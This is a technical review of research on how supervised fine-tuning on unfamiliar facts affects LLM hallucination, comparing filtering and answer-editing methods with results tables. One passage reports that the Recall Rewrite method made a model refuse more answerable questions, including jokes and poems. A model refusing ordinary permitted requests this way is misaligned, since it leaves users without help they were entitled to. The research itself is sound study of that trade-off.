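In one experiment, models trained by reinforcement learning received +2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. They guessed on unfamiliar questions if abstaining also scored −3, and abstained if it scored 0. In the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the speaker argues that post-training commonly penalises "I don't know" as heavily as an error, which makes guessing worthwhile. If so, a later stage of training may teach a model to guess even if its developer selected the SFT examples perfectly.

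### Reward models and longer answers

Kang and colleagues also tested the hypothesis on reward models, which score another model's answers during reinforcement learning. They trained a reward model to predict whether an answer was correct. Half of the familiar training examples were correct answers and half were wrong. When all of the unfamiliar training examples were correct, the model rated unfamiliar answers as correct at test time, and when they were all wrong, it rated them as wrong. This matches the pattern in the MMLU experiment, even though the model here outputs a judgement instead of an answer.

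Kang and colleagues then used this result to improve the factual precision of longer answers, namely biographies and plot summaries of films and books. A reward model that gives high scores to claims it can't check would teach the language model to make more of them. They therefore built a "conservative" reward model from Llama 2 7B and trained it on answers sampled from that same base model. Where the subject was unfamiliar, these answers were mostly wrong, so the reward model learned to give low scores to unfamiliar claims. For comparison, they trained a standard reward model on answers from GPT-3.5, which might include facts that Llama 2 had not learned.

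| Training | True claims in biographies | True claims in plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 47% | 45% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning with the standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning with the conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

The model trained with the conservative reward made at least as many true claims as the model trained with SFT alone and far fewer false ones, partly by saying less about obscure subjects. On *Sam and Friends*, an early puppet programme, the SFT model invented a small yellow dog and his owner, while the other model said only that it was a series of short films with puppets. Kang and colleagues measured factual precision but did not test whether the models' confidence matched their accuracy.

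### Later evidence and open objections

The peer-reviewed version, published in 2025, also reports the TriviaQA experiments on Mistral 7B, with similar results. The pattern is therefore not unique to Llama 2, although the same researchers ran both sets of experiments and the two models are similar in size. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 are relevant to parts of the argument but do not repeat the experiments.

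The clearest evidence that a few examples can teach a model to guess on new questions comes from video models. In *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, on data that included 147 guesses as targets. They then tested it on 300 questions from another dataset about what would happen next in a clip. The base model declined to answer most of them, while the fine-tuned model guessed on 73.7% and was right on about a third of those guesses. However, the prompt listed guessing as one of three permitted responses, and the model labeled its guesses as guesses. The result supports the premise that a type of response carries over to new questions, but it doesn't show that unwarranted certainty does.

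Facts themselves seem to carry over much less. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) reports an experiment with the Gene Ontology, a catalogue that gives each biological term an identifier. The researchers fine-tuned a model on some of the terms and tested it on 379 others that it had got wrong beforehand. After 20 passes over the training data, it gave the right identifier for only 22 of them (5.8%). Successes were much more likely where the base model could already produce the right identifier in at least one random sample, so most of what looked like generalisation may have been better recall. A model that learns to state identifiers in this way has little basis for identifying a new term. The experiment did not measure the model's confidence.

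*Does This Look Familiar to You?* (2025), which estimated familiarity from a model's internal representations, reports a partly contrary result. Training on unfamiliar data was associated with higher entropy, meaning that the model spread its probability more widely over possible outputs. It also improved performance on multiple-choice questions and reading comprehension, but hurt performance when the model had to write whole sentences. The researchers interpret the higher entropy as a sign of better generalisation and less overconfidence, but the blind-guess hypothesis would also predict higher entropy on questions the model can't answer. Entropy alone can't show which interpretation is right, because calibration depends on how often the answers are correct.

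Some readers who commented on Goldberg's note objected that its argument assumes fine-tuning leaves the model's knowledge unchanged. That may be reasonable if developers adjust only the last few layers of the network. If they update every parameter, as in pretraining, they may teach the model the missing fact along with the habit of answering. Kang and colleagues don't answer this objection, since they used LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. The Gene Ontology result suggests that updating every parameter would help only with facts in the training data, because the model would still lack most others.

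The other objection was that in OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, an early assistant model, the SFT models hallucinated less than the base model. Another reader replied that the figure pooled models of different sizes. Even at face value, the figure compares a model before and after SFT, whereas Kang and colleagues compared SFT runs that differed in their unfamiliar targets. SFT could reduce hallucination overall, but by less than it would with better targets.

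The experiments by Kang and colleagues support the premises about the loss and about carry-over, but only for two seven-billion-parameter models and test questions much like the training ones. The researchers assumed the remaining premise, that targets contain facts the model lacks, when they built their datasets. They also kept the unfamiliar examples in every run and changed only the answers. If a developer deletes these examples, the formula for the blind guess has nothing to sum over, so it cannot predict how the model will answer unfamiliar questions. The remaining targets would all be plain statements of fact, and the model might answer unfamiliar questions in the same way.

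## The case for leaving unfamiliar examples out of the training set

The simplest way to handle unfamiliar examples is to test the base model on each one before fine-tuning and delete the ones it fails. The main evidence for deletion comes from an experiment by Gekhman and colleagues, who designed SliCK for it. SliCK samples the model's answers and sorts examples into four categories, from HighlyKnown to Unknown.

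### Varying the share of unfamiliar facts

The researchers fine-tuned PaLM 2-S on questions of 12 types, such as where a person was born or who someone married. Each training set had 6,142 examples and the same mix of question types, but the share of Unknown examples ranged from none to all.

Gekhman and colleagues also removed any training example that shared a subject or an answer with the test questions, so fine-tuning could not teach the model a test answer. If one model scored lower than another, it had made poorer use of what it learned in pretraining. The researchers therefore treat a drop in test accuracy as an increase in hallucination, by which they mean wrong answers to questions the base model could answer. About a third of the 10,481 test questions were Unknown, so a model that used its stored facts perfectly would score about 67%.

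Each run lasted 50 passes over the data, by which time the model reproduced every training answer. The researchers also tested the model on separate development questions after each pass to see what early stopping would have given. The early-stopped model is the version that scored highest on these questions, usually after five to ten passes.

A larger share of Unknown examples lowered test accuracy at every training length, and longer training widened the drop to as much as about 14 points. Because the size of the set was fixed, each Unknown example replaced a Known one, so the drop might have come from having fewer Known examples rather than from any harm done by the Unknown ones. Gekhman and colleagues therefore trained a control for each mixture, deleting the Unknown examples without replacing them. This left about 4,600 examples in the set that had been 25% Unknown.

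With early stopping, removing the Unknown examples from the training set made almost no difference to accuracy. After 50 passes, the full sets gave clearly lower accuracy than the filtered sets, and the gap grew with the share of Unknown examples. Accuracy with the filtered sets fell very little with the extra training.

The difference comes from the speed of learning. PaLM 2-S fitted Unknown examples much more slowly than Known ones. At the early-stopping point it could reproduce most of the Known training answers and only a small fraction of the Unknown ones, and test accuracy fell as it went on to memorise the rest. Gekhman and colleagues fitted a linear regression to the results after every pass of every run:

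test accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · K − 8.3 · U

K is the share of the whole training set made up of Known examples that the model has fitted, and U is the same for Unknown examples. The regression accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.86). For a training set that is half Known and half Unknown, the formula predicts an accuracy of about 40.6% (36.9 + 3.65) when the model has fitted all the Known examples and none of the Unknown ones, and 36.4% once it has fitted the Unknown examples too. The measured accuracies were 43.0% with early stopping and 38.8% after 50 passes. Both predictions are over two points too low, but the predicted fall of 4.2 points matches the measured one.

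Fitting Unknown examples also lowered accuracy on questions unlike those in the training data. On seven held-out question types, including who founded an organisation and who owns something, a regression gave coefficients of +3.2 for fitted Known examples and −3.0 for fitted Unknown ones, with an R² of 0.95. The largest fall in accuracy was about 6 points. Memorising where an obscure village is, for example, made the model slightly worse at naming founders. Gekhman and colleagues think this suggests the model learned a general habit of giving answers it has no grounds for. Other researchers think the new facts overwrite stored ones.

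Repeating the runs at learning rates ten times higher and ten times lower gave similar results. But all the runs used the same model and the same kind of short question, because labelling the data and training for 50 passes took so much compute.

### The most familiar examples are not the best

Gekhman and colleagues also tested whether HighlyKnown examples are the best training data, as one might expect if Unknown examples are the worst. They again used training sets of 6,142 examples, each drawn from a single category, plus one set that kept the natural proportions of the data. The table gives accuracy on the whole test set.

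| Training examples | With early stopping | After 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown only | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| MaybeKnown only | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| WeaklyKnown only | 39.2% | 35.4% |
| Unknown only | 37.5% | 25.8% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5% | 41.8% |

Training on MaybeKnown examples, which the base model gets right with some prompts and wrong with others, gave accuracy about three points higher than training on HighlyKnown ones. Nearly all of the gain was on MaybeKnown test questions, where accuracy rose from 60.1% to 69.9%. On HighlyKnown questions, the two models scored 98.4% and 98.7%. One plausible explanation is that examples a model never gets wrong teach it little about retrieving facts it recalls unreliably.

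WeaklyKnown examples were harmful after long training, though less so than Unknown ones. Deleting only Unknown examples therefore leaves some risk in the data, while keeping only HighlyKnown examples lowers accuracy. This evidence suggests that it is best to select examples from the middle of the familiarity scale.

After 50 passes on Unknown examples alone, accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions dropped from 95.6% to 55.8% (bottom rows of the table). That is about 980 more wrong answers on 2,464 questions the base model had answered reliably.

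### Accuracy is not calibration

All of these results are exact-match accuracy. Gekhman and colleagues did not record how much probability their models gave to their answers, so the experiment can't show whether deleting unfamiliar examples preserves calibration.

If the model trained only on Unknown examples kept the same average confidence while its accuracy fell from 37.5% to 25.8%, its overconfidence grew by nearly 12 points. Its confidence may well have risen, since it had learned to reproduce every training answer, and training lowers the loss by pushing the probability of those answers towards 1. But high confidence on memorised questions does not necessarily carry over to new ones, and the blind-guess hypothesis predicts low token probabilities on unfamiliar questions.

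The finding that Unknown examples are neutral under early stopping also rests on accuracy, which doesn't reflect a model's confidence. Every model scored close to zero on the third of test questions that were Unknown, whatever it had trained on. A model that gave those wrong answers at confidence 0.1 would get the same score as one that gave them at 0.9. Unfamiliar examples could therefore leave accuracy unchanged and still damage calibration on the questions where a user most needs a warning.

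### Filtering general instruction data

Short questions with one right answer are easy to test for familiarity, but instruction data also include essays, explanations and lists. *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces NOVA, a filter for such data that scores the instruction and the target separately, then checks quality.

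Internal consistency probing scores the instruction. The base model writes ten responses to it at temperature 0.7, with a few worked examples in the prompt. For each response, the method takes the vector of numbers that the network's last layer computes at the final token, which roughly encodes what the response means. Ten similar vectors suggest that the model has a settled answer, and ten scattered ones suggest that it is guessing. To put a number on the scatter, Si and colleagues treat the vectors as draws from a normal distribution with covariance matrix Σ and compute its differential entropy:

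F_ins = ½ · log det Σ + constant

The published equations are not enough to reproduce this, so it helps to check the code as well. With ten vectors of several thousand numbers each, the determinant of Σ is zero and its logarithm is undefined, so the calculation needs a correction that the equations leave out. The last equation also sums the eigenvalues of Σ when it should sum their logarithms.

Consistency alone doesn't show whether the model agrees with the target, which may come from a human expert or a stronger model. Semantic equivalence identification measures that agreement. A small model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another compares the ten responses in pairs, and two responses that imply each other go into the same cluster. The target then joins the cluster it matches best, and the score F_res is that cluster's share of the ten responses. If six responses mean the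 same thing as the target, F_res is 0.6, and if none does, it is near 0.

Familiarity is F_res divided by F_ins, so it is highest when the responses agree with each other and with the target. Si and colleagues found that selecting on familiarity alone made the model worse at following instructions, so they trained a second small model to predict quality, on 3,751 examples that linguists had revised. They then ranked each example by the average of its familiarity rank and its quality rank. The top 5%, 10% or 15% become the training set.

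They applied the filter to two versions of Alpaca, a set of about 52,000 instructions, one with answers from an older OpenAI model and one with answers from GPT-4. In most experiments, they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B for three passes. The table shows results for the GPT-4 version. Factual precision is measured on generated biographies. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 grades answers to 80 open-ended questions.

| Training data | Factual precision | MT-Bench |
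|---|---|---|
| All examples | 41.9% | 64.3 |
| 5%, by quality only | 43.7% | 65.2 |
| 5%, by familiarity only | 55.6% | 48.6 |
| 5%, by both (NOVA) | 50.5% | 64.6 |

The quality-only and familiarity-only rows are the most informative because both use about 2,600 examples and the same number of passes. Selecting for familiarity instead of quality raised factual precision by about 12 points and lowered the MT-Bench score by almost 17. NOVA keeps most of the gain in factual precision and nearly all of the instruction-following performance.

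NOVA's advantage over other filters is smaller than its advantage over the full dataset. Si and colleagues also tried three published methods that select for quality, difficulty or usefulness without measuring what the base model knows. At 5% of the same data, these reached a precision of 46.7% to 47.2%, so more than half of NOVA's gain over the full dataset can be achieved without measuring familiarity. Familiarity seems to matter more on LongFact, which asks for long descriptions of objects and concepts. NOVA scored 87.7% there, against 82.6% for the full dataset and at most 84.7% for the other filters.

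The gain did not come from answering fewer prompts or making fewer statements. Every model answered every biography prompt, and NOVA's biographies contained slightly more statements than those of the model trained on all the data (33.8 against 32.0). The method also raised the precision of other base models, from 53.7% to 60.9% for Llama 3 70B with the GPT-4 answers and from 40.3% to 49.1% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model with the older answers.

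Si and colleagues argue that high-quality answers introduce unfamiliar facts because experts and strong models go into more detail. Their unfiltered runs are consistent with this. Replacing the older answers with GPT-4's raised Llama 3 8B's MT-Bench score from 51.9 to 64.3 and almost doubled the number of statements per biography, while precision stayed about the same (42.4% and 41.9%).

NOVA prioritizes examples on which all ten responses agree with the target, which are close to SliCK's HighlyKnown category. In the PaLM 2-S experiment, however, Gekhman and colleagues got better accuracy from less certain examples. Both choices may be right for their own task, since Gekhman and colleagues measured short answers and Si and colleagues measured biographies. Still, a version of NOVA that takes the middle of the familiarity ranking would be worth trying.

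In their one small check of confidence, Si and colleagues averaged the perplexity of each model's 15 lowest-scoring answers to LongFact's questions about objects. The average was higher for NOVA, and they conclude that the filter reduces overconfidence in false statements. The result is consistent with that conclusion, but it would also appear if the model were less confident about everything, including true statements. Fifteen answers per model, with no comparison against correct ones, can't establish calibration.

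### What developers report

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) adopts the principle, citing Gekhman and colleagues, that post-training should teach a model to "know what it knows" rather than add knowledge. Meta's developers took passages from the pretraining data and had Llama 3 write a factual question about each one, answer it several times, and grade the answers. They used the results to train the model to answer questions it had knowledge about and refuse those it was unsure of.

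Meta's developers drew Llama 3's questions from pretraining documents, so the model had at least seen each fact, and then sampled its answers to check whether it could produce that fact. When it couldn't, they kept the question and paired it with a refusal, so Llama 3 is also a precedent for keeping unfamiliar questions in the training set.

Two later reports describe filters that don't measure what the base model knows. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes selecting SFT data by language, by whether software could verify the final answer of a reasoning problem and, for other data, by a language model's ratings of helpfulness and safety. If Si and colleagues are right about quality, a helpfulness judge might even favour answers with more unfamiliar detail. The pipeline in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) removes repetitive or harmful text, personal information, unnatural mixtures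 of languages and overlap with test sets, leaving 871,000 examples. Two reports are weak evidence of how common familiarity filters are, especially since developers often describe their data only in outline.

### Does early stopping make filtering unnecessary?

The experiment that supports filtering also provides evidence against it, because Unknown examples did no measurable harm with early stopping. The natural mixture, about a third of it Unknown, scored 43.5% against 43.6% for MaybeKnown examples alone, a difference that is not statistically significant. Early stopping takes no extra compute, whereas SliCK takes a lot. A developer who trains on short factual questions and monitors accuracy on similar questions therefore has little reason to filter.

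Gekhman and colleagues point out that early stopping may work less well when a developer trains a model on many tasks at once, as with a general assistant, because each task has its own best stopping point. The best stopping point for mathematics may come after the model has started to memorise unfamiliar birthplaces. Filtering out unfamiliar examples removes that conflict, since longer training hardly hurt the models they trained on filtered data.

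Developers also do not always stop training when held-out scores stop improving. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for post-training, describes three passes over about nine million examples. Held-out scores flattened within the first pass, while the training loss dropped at the start of each later one, to 0.38 and then 0.34, which the report attributes to the model seeing the same data again. HyperCLOVA X THINK was trained for four passes. Both are fewer than the five to ten passes at which accuracy peaked for PaLM 2-S, so the harm may never have set in. But the number of passes is a poor guide to harm across models, datasets and learning rates. In the regression, the harm depends on how many unfamiliar examples the model has fitted. A developer could track that directly by labelling a few thousand training examples and checking how many of the Unknown ones the model can reproduce.

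Evidence from longer answers suggests that unfamiliar examples do some harm at ordinary training lengths. Si and colleagues trained for only three passes and still saw the 12-point difference between selecting by familiarity and selecting by quality. Becker and colleagues ran a test closer to the PaLM 2-S design on real instruction data. They fine-tuned Qwen3 4B on three versions of the same answers, in which the claims that depended on knowledge were all familiar, half familiar and half unfamiliar, or all unfamiliar. The prompts and the number of refusals were the same in all three. On biographies, 51.8% of the model's claims were true after training on the familiar version, 39.5% after the even mixture and 39.1% after the unfamiliar version.

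Becker and colleagues found that the model trained on an even mixture of familiar and unfamiliar claims did about as badly as the one trained only on unfamiliar claims. Part of the benefit of training on familiar claims came from the model choosing which questions to answer. It declined to write 214 of 500 biographies, while the others declined 13 and 4. On WildHalu, a broader set of 500 subjects, it declined 97 and its advantage was about six points. The study measured factual precision and refusals, not calibration.

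Even with early stopping, unfamiliar examples fill places in the training set that more useful examples could take. In the sets of equal size, stopping early with only Unknown examples gave 37.5% accuracy, six points lower than with MaybeKnown examples. A developer who can write or train on only a limited number of examples does better to choose facts that the model partly knows.

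## Editing answers so they contain only what the model knows

Deleting whole examples wastes a lot of data when the answers are long. Becker and colleagues split 3,467 answers from Open Assistant, a set of crowd-sourced conversations, into about 64,000 claims. Qwen3 4B could not reliably recall 13% of the claims, but two thirds of the answers contained at least one of them. Dropping those answers would remove about 2,300 examples to get rid of 8,200 claims.

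Editing methods keep the prompt and change the answer. FLAME and Evidence Rewrite use answers that the base model writes. UNIT_cut and Recall Rewrite start from the human answer and remove claims the base model seems not to know.

### Answers written by the base model

In a small experiment at the start of *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 7B write biographies of 500 people, once from memory and once with retrieved documents in the prompt. On 183 test subjects, retrieval raised the share of true claims from 39.1% to 55.4%. But a model fine-tuned on the retrieval-assisted biographies was slightly less accurate than one fine-tuned on the biographies written from memory (35.7% against 37.9%).

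A two-point gap on 183 subjects is weak evidence, but the gap was much larger with direct preference optimisation. Precision fell to 23.5% when the better answer came from retrieval and the worse one from memory, compared with 41.6% when both came from the base model and the more accurate one counted as better. Lin and colleagues concluded that the retrieved facts were new to the model, and that learning to produce them encouraged it to state things it did not know.

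FLAME applies this lesson to general instructions. Its SFT stage has three steps:

1. A model that has already had ordinary SFT judges whether each prompt needs a factual answer. A request for a brief history of coffee does, and a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon does not.
2. Prompts that need no facts keep their human answers. For each of the others, the base model sees five similar prompts with their human answers, then writes ten answers of its own.
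3. The developer fine-tunes the base model on the combined set.

Lin and colleagues did this with Llama 2 70B and 3,200 Open Assistant prompts. Factual precision on biographies rose from 44.7% with ordinary SFT to 49.5%. The average biography lost about one true claim (21.1 to 19.9) and seven false ones (26.8 to 19.5). On 805 general instructions, an automatic judge preferred the FLAME model to the ordinary one 51.2% of the time, so it followed instructions about as well. Precision rose less on factual instructions from the same test (38.6% to 41.4%) and did not improve on a third set (54.4% and 54.2%). The base model reached 53.1% on biographies when prompted with five examples, so FLAME recovered a little over half of the precision lost through ordinary SFT.

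A base model's own answers contain its mistakes, so Becker and colleagues designed Evidence Rewrite to check them. The base model writes an answer, then a version twice as long to compensate for later cuts. GPT-4o mini splits the text into claims and compares each one with passages retrieved from Wikipedia. It then writes a new answer using only the supported claims, or a refusal if too few are left. A supported claim may still be a lucky guess, since the base model has to produce it only once.

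### Cutting improbable claims

*Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) describes UNIT_cut, which edits the human answer using the base model's token probabilities. A plain probability would be misleading because it mixes several kinds of uncertainty. *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2024) separates uncertainty about which claim to make next, about which words to use, and about the fact itself. Only the last matters for checking, and the paper's measure, claim-conditioned probability (CCP), is meant to isolate it.

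For each token in a claim, the method takes the base model's most probable alternatives. A small model that judges whether one text implies another sorts them into those that keep the meaning, those that contradict it and those that do neither. Then

CCP(token) = P(same meaning) / [P(same meaning) + P(contradiction)]

uncertainty(claim) = 1 − Π CCP(token)

Suppose the target contains the claim that Paris has a population of 2 million, and at the position of "2" the base model gives 0.3 to "2", 0.1 to "two", 0.2 to "3" and 0.4 to words such as "about" that don't yet commit to a number. The probability of the token "2" is 0.3, but its CCP is (0.3 + 0.1)/(0.3 + 0.1 + 0.2), or 0.67, because CCP counts "two" as agreeing with "2" and leaves out the words that don't commit to a number. If every other token in the claim has a CCP of 1, the uncertainty of the claim is 1 − 0.67, or 0.33.

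Wu and colleagues compute this for every claim in the dataset and call the most uncertain quarter unfamiliar. A language model then rewrites each answer using only the remaining claims, or replaces it with an apology if none remain. Because the cut-off is relative, the method removes the same share of claims for a strong base model as for a weak one unless the developer changes the cut-off.

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B for three passes on various mixtures of two sets of human-written answers. They tested the models on biographies and the broader WildHalu set. Factual precision rose on both tests in all 16 combinations of model and data. With the largest set of information-seeking answers, precision on biographies rose from 50.2% to 70.5% for Llama and from 49.6% to 54.4% for Qwen. GPT-4o also judged how informative the answers were, regardless of whether they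 were true. Llama's informativeness score fell in every comparison, while Qwen's rose in 11 of 16. Wu and colleagues also propose UNIT_ref, which leaves the answer whole and adds a list of its doubtful claims.

CCP scores each claim given the text before it, so it can miss errors carried over from earlier claims. If an answer works out a = 2 + 2 as 3 and then b = a + 1 as 4, the second step looks certain because it follows from the first. Wu and colleagues therefore restrict CCP to answers that consist mostly of independent facts.

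### Asking the base model about each claim

Recall Rewrite replaces token probabilities with questions. A stronger "teacher" model, GPT-5 mini, lists the knowledge that a human answer depends on, including unstated knowledge such as the structure of a haiku. Claims that need no special knowledge always stay. For each of the others, the teacher writes five questions that make sense on their own, and the base model answers each one twice at temperature 0.5. The teacher then marks whether each of the ten answers states the claim, contradicts it or does neither. A claim stays if both conditions hold:

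- at least two of the five questions received an answer that states it
- at most two questions received an answer that contradicts it.

Suppose a target contains this sentence about an invented painter: "Anna Holm, a Danish painter born in 1874, studied in Paris." The table shows one possible set of test results.

| Claim | The ten answers | Questions with a matching answer | Questions with a contradicting answer | Result |
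|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holm was a Danish painter | Eight say so; both answers to one question say Norwegian | 4 | 1 | Kept |
| Holm was born in 1874 | One says 1874; nine give other years | 1 | 5 | Removed |
| Holm studied in Paris | Two say Paris, to different questions; one says Copenhagen; seven name no city | 2 | 1 | Kept |

The teacher makes the smallest edit that removes the date, leaving "Anna Holm, a Danish painter, studied in Paris." If too little of an answer remains to be useful, the target becomes a fixed refusal.

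The Paris claim passes with only two right answers in ten, so the test is lenient towards vague answers, but it rejects most random guesses. If a model guesses evenly among fifty states, the fact will usually pass SliCK. To pass Recall Rewrite, the model would need two right answers to at least three of the questions, which almost never happens. Even for a question with two possible answers, random guessing would pass only about 10% of the time. A model that makes the same lucky guess every time would still pass.

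On the Open Assistant data, Recall Rewrite removed 8,199 claims and turned 302 answers into refusals. Some removed claims were true, such as one that dark matter makes up about 85% of the universe's matter. All ten of Qwen3 4B's own answers gave 27%, which is dark matter's share of all mass and energy.

Other removals were the teacher's mistakes. One removed claim was that Warsaw became the capital of Poland-Lithuania in 1596. The claim was there to supply the year, which nine of the ten answers got right, but the teacher removed it because every question also asked for the city and three answers named the wrong one. About 19% of the removed claims were not contradicted by any answer. In 114 of the 302 refusals, the teacher had removed at most a quarter of the claims that needed knowledge, and in seven, including one for a logic puzzle, it had removed none.

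Using the teacher cost about $44. At the same rate, processing the 871,000 training examples for Step 3.5 Flash would cost about $11,000, and the base model would also have to generate roughly 100 million short answers. Becker and colleagues consider the method too expensive for large datasets, but this cost seems manageable for a large developer.

### The four methods compared

Becker and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 4B on the original Open Assistant data and on four edited versions, using the same settings. They tested each model on 500 WildHalu subjects and 500 biographies, and checked the answers with an automatic fact-checker. All the prompts ask for a description of one named person or thing, so the results may not extend to other kinds of factual questions. In the table, precision is the share of claims that the checker judged true, excluding refusals.

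| Training answers | WildHalu precision | True claims | Refusals | Biography precision | True claims | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original human answers | 76.6% | 8,059 | 2 | 36.0% | 5,061 | 4 |
| FLAME | 73.0% | 7,882 | 6 | 34.0% | 5,066 | 6 |
| UNIT_cut | 81.2% | 8,111 | 0 | 45.1% | 5,043 | 3 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 80.1% | 7,842 | 1 | 42.3% | 3,663 | 6 |
| Recall Rewrite | 84.2% | 6,157 | 55 | 56.2% | 2,561 | 252 |

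FLAME did not help here. Becker and colleagues point out that it treats everything the base model writes as knowledge, so the training data include the model's false claims. Evidence Rewrite's better results fit this explanation, since it starts from the same kind of answer but removes unsupported claims. Model size probably matters too. Lin and colleagues got their clearest SFT gain with a 70-billion-parameter model, which stores far more facts than a four-billion-parameter one. When they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on self-written biographies, its precision was slightly lower than the base model's (37.9% against 39.1%).

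UNIT_cut raised precision by 5 to 9 points with almost no change in the number of true claims. Recall Rewrite gained more precision but made about half as many true claims on biographies. Part of its gain there came from refusing to write about obscure people. It declined 252 biographies, and for 224 of those people the model trained on the original answers had written text that was less than 40% true. On the 248 people whom both models wrote about, 56% of Recall Rewrite's claims were true, compared with 49% of the other model's. The same comparison on WildHalu gives 84% and 79%. Recall Rewrite therefore made the answers about 5 to 8 points more accurate, and the rest of its gain came from refusals.

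The model's refusals in turn depend on the 302 refusals in the training data. When Becker and colleagues kept only 100 of them, the model declined 66 biographies instead of 252, and precision fell to 43.9%. This was slightly below the precision of UNIT_cut, which made 5,043 true claims compared with Recall Rewrite's 2,989. Stricter versions of the recall test brought precision back to about 50%, again with roughly 3,000 true claims.

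Becker and colleagues repeated part of the comparison with OLMo 3 7B, an open model whose developers publish a checkpoint after each stage of post-training. Recall Rewrite raised precision from 77.9% to 82.7% on WildHalu, with 40 refusals, and from 37.3% to 47.3% on biographies, with 120 refusals. The developers' final model, which was also trained with preference optimisation and reinforcement learning, did worse than Recall Rewrite on WildHalu (78.5%) and better on biographies (51.8%).

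### Refusals and general ability

UnknownBench tests whether a model refuses the right questions. It pairs answerable questions with unanswerable ones, which rest on a false premise or mention something invented. Recall is the share of unanswerable questions that the model refuses, and precision is the share of its refusals that are for unanswerable questions. Each cell gives the result for the original answers, then for Recall Rewrite. The last column can be calculated from the other two because each set has equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions.

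| Question set | Recall | Precision | Answerable questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| False premises | 57% → 64% | 83% → 74% | 11% → 23% |
| Invented concepts | 44% → 66% | 79% → 71% | 12% → 27% |
| A noun swapped for an invented one | 51% → 79% | 68% → 63% | 24% → 47% |

Recall Rewrite mostly made Qwen3 4B more likely to refuse, and only slightly better at choosing when to refuse. Counting both kinds of error, accuracy changed by −1.8, +3.8 and +2.6 points on the three sets.

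General ability changed little. The average score over tests of coding, arithmetic, instruction-following and common misconceptions was 69.8% with the original answers and 68.9% with Recall Rewrite, and the other three methods scored between 68.2% and 69.4%. Recall Rewrite lost 3.2 points on instruction-following, which Becker and colleagues trace to 30 refused prompts, mostly requests for creative writing such as jokes and poems. The teacher had turned some such requests into refusals in the training data.

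### Varying only the share of familiar claims

The four methods differ in several ways at once, so the clearest evidence that familiarity matters is still Becker and colleagues' experiment, which compared familiar, evenly mixed and unfamiliar versions of the same answers. The 12-point gain in precision on biographies came with a loss of coverage, because the model trained only on familiar claims declined so many of the prompts. It made 2,679 true claims, against 4,268 for the even mixture and 3,680 for the unfamiliar version.

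All three models were trained on the same refusals, but only the one trained on familiar claims learned to refuse widely. Kang and colleagues' experiment with randomly assigned refusals suggests this is because training a model to refuse some unfamiliar questions and answer others with unfamiliar facts doesn't consistently link refusing with not knowing. The UnknownBench results fit this explanation, since the model trained only on familiar claims had the best balance of precision and recall on all three sets.

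One comparison is some evidence against the claim that unfamiliar facts drive hallucination. The model trained only on unfamiliar claims was no less accurate on biographies (39.1%) than the one trained on the original answers (36.0%), in which about four fifths of the claims that needed knowledge were familiar. The two runs also differed in their number of examples, their refusals and the length of their answers, which may have affected the result. Still, if harm grew with the share of unfamiliar claims, the model trained on the original answers should have been much more accurate. The experiment also did not control the number of claims per answer, which varied from 16.5 in the familiar version to 12.6 in the unfamiliar one, and it covered only one small model and one small dataset.

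None of these studies measured ECE, so they can't show whether editing preserves calibration in token probabilities. They provide a little more evidence about the certainty expressed in the answers. Except for UNIT_ref, which flags doubtful claims, the methods teach a model to state a claim plainly or leave it out. When the Recall Rewrite model did write a biography, it averaged 8.0 false claims and 10.3 true ones. When asked about the Pokémon Glaceon, it described wings that Glaceon does not have.

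## The case for keeping unfamiliar questions and training uncertain answers

Deleting an unfamiliar example removes the question as well as the answer. Some researchers would keep the question because they think a model learns where to express doubt from questions it gets wrong. Gekhman and colleagues mention the loss of such questions as a possible drawback of their own filter. The trivia experiment by Kang and colleagues also supports keeping them, since Llama 2 7B learned to decline the right questions only when the refusals in its training data were for unfamiliar questions. Researchers who keep these questions can leave the true answer and add a warning, replace the answer with "I don't know", or train the model to state how likely it is to be right.

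### Adding a warning to the true answer

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) has the base model answer each training question once, then labels the example certain if the answer matches the reference and uncertain otherwise. Every training target keeps the true answer, followed by a question asking whether the model is sure and the reply "I am sure" or "I am unsure". The paper also tests a version that replaces the answers to uncertain questions with an expression of doubt, and later studies often mean this version when they refer to R-Tuning.

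At test time, the model answers, is asked the same question about its certainty as in training, and completes "I am" with "sure" or "unsure". Zhang and colleagues combine the probability of this reply with the probability of the answer to get a confidence score. In training, though, "I am unsure" always follows a true answer, so the model never learns from examples of doubt about its own mistakes. The loss also still includes the true answers to unfamiliar questions. If copying such answers teaches a model to guess, this version of R-Tuning teaches it to guess and then say it is unsure.

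The researchers trained open models of 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters for one pass over either MMLU or ParaRel, a set of factual questions. Their main measure was average precision, which is high when a model is more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. R-Tuning beat ordinary SFT in 10 of 12 comparisons. Seven of those gains were under 2.5 points, and the other three, all for the 13-billion-parameter model, were 10 to 17 points.

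Average precision depends only on ranking, so the ordinary models' lower scores can't show that they are miscalibrated, although Zhang and colleagues interpret them that way. They do report an improvement in ECE for a variant called R-Tuning-U, which sorts the questions without reference answers. The model answers each question ten times, and the half of the questions with the most varied answers get "I am unsure". In all 12 comparisons, R-Tuning-U also had higher average precision than an ordinary fine-tuned model whose confidence came from agreement among ten samples at test time. Training a model to express doubt may therefore work better than sampling it repeatedly at test time, and it needs less compute per question.

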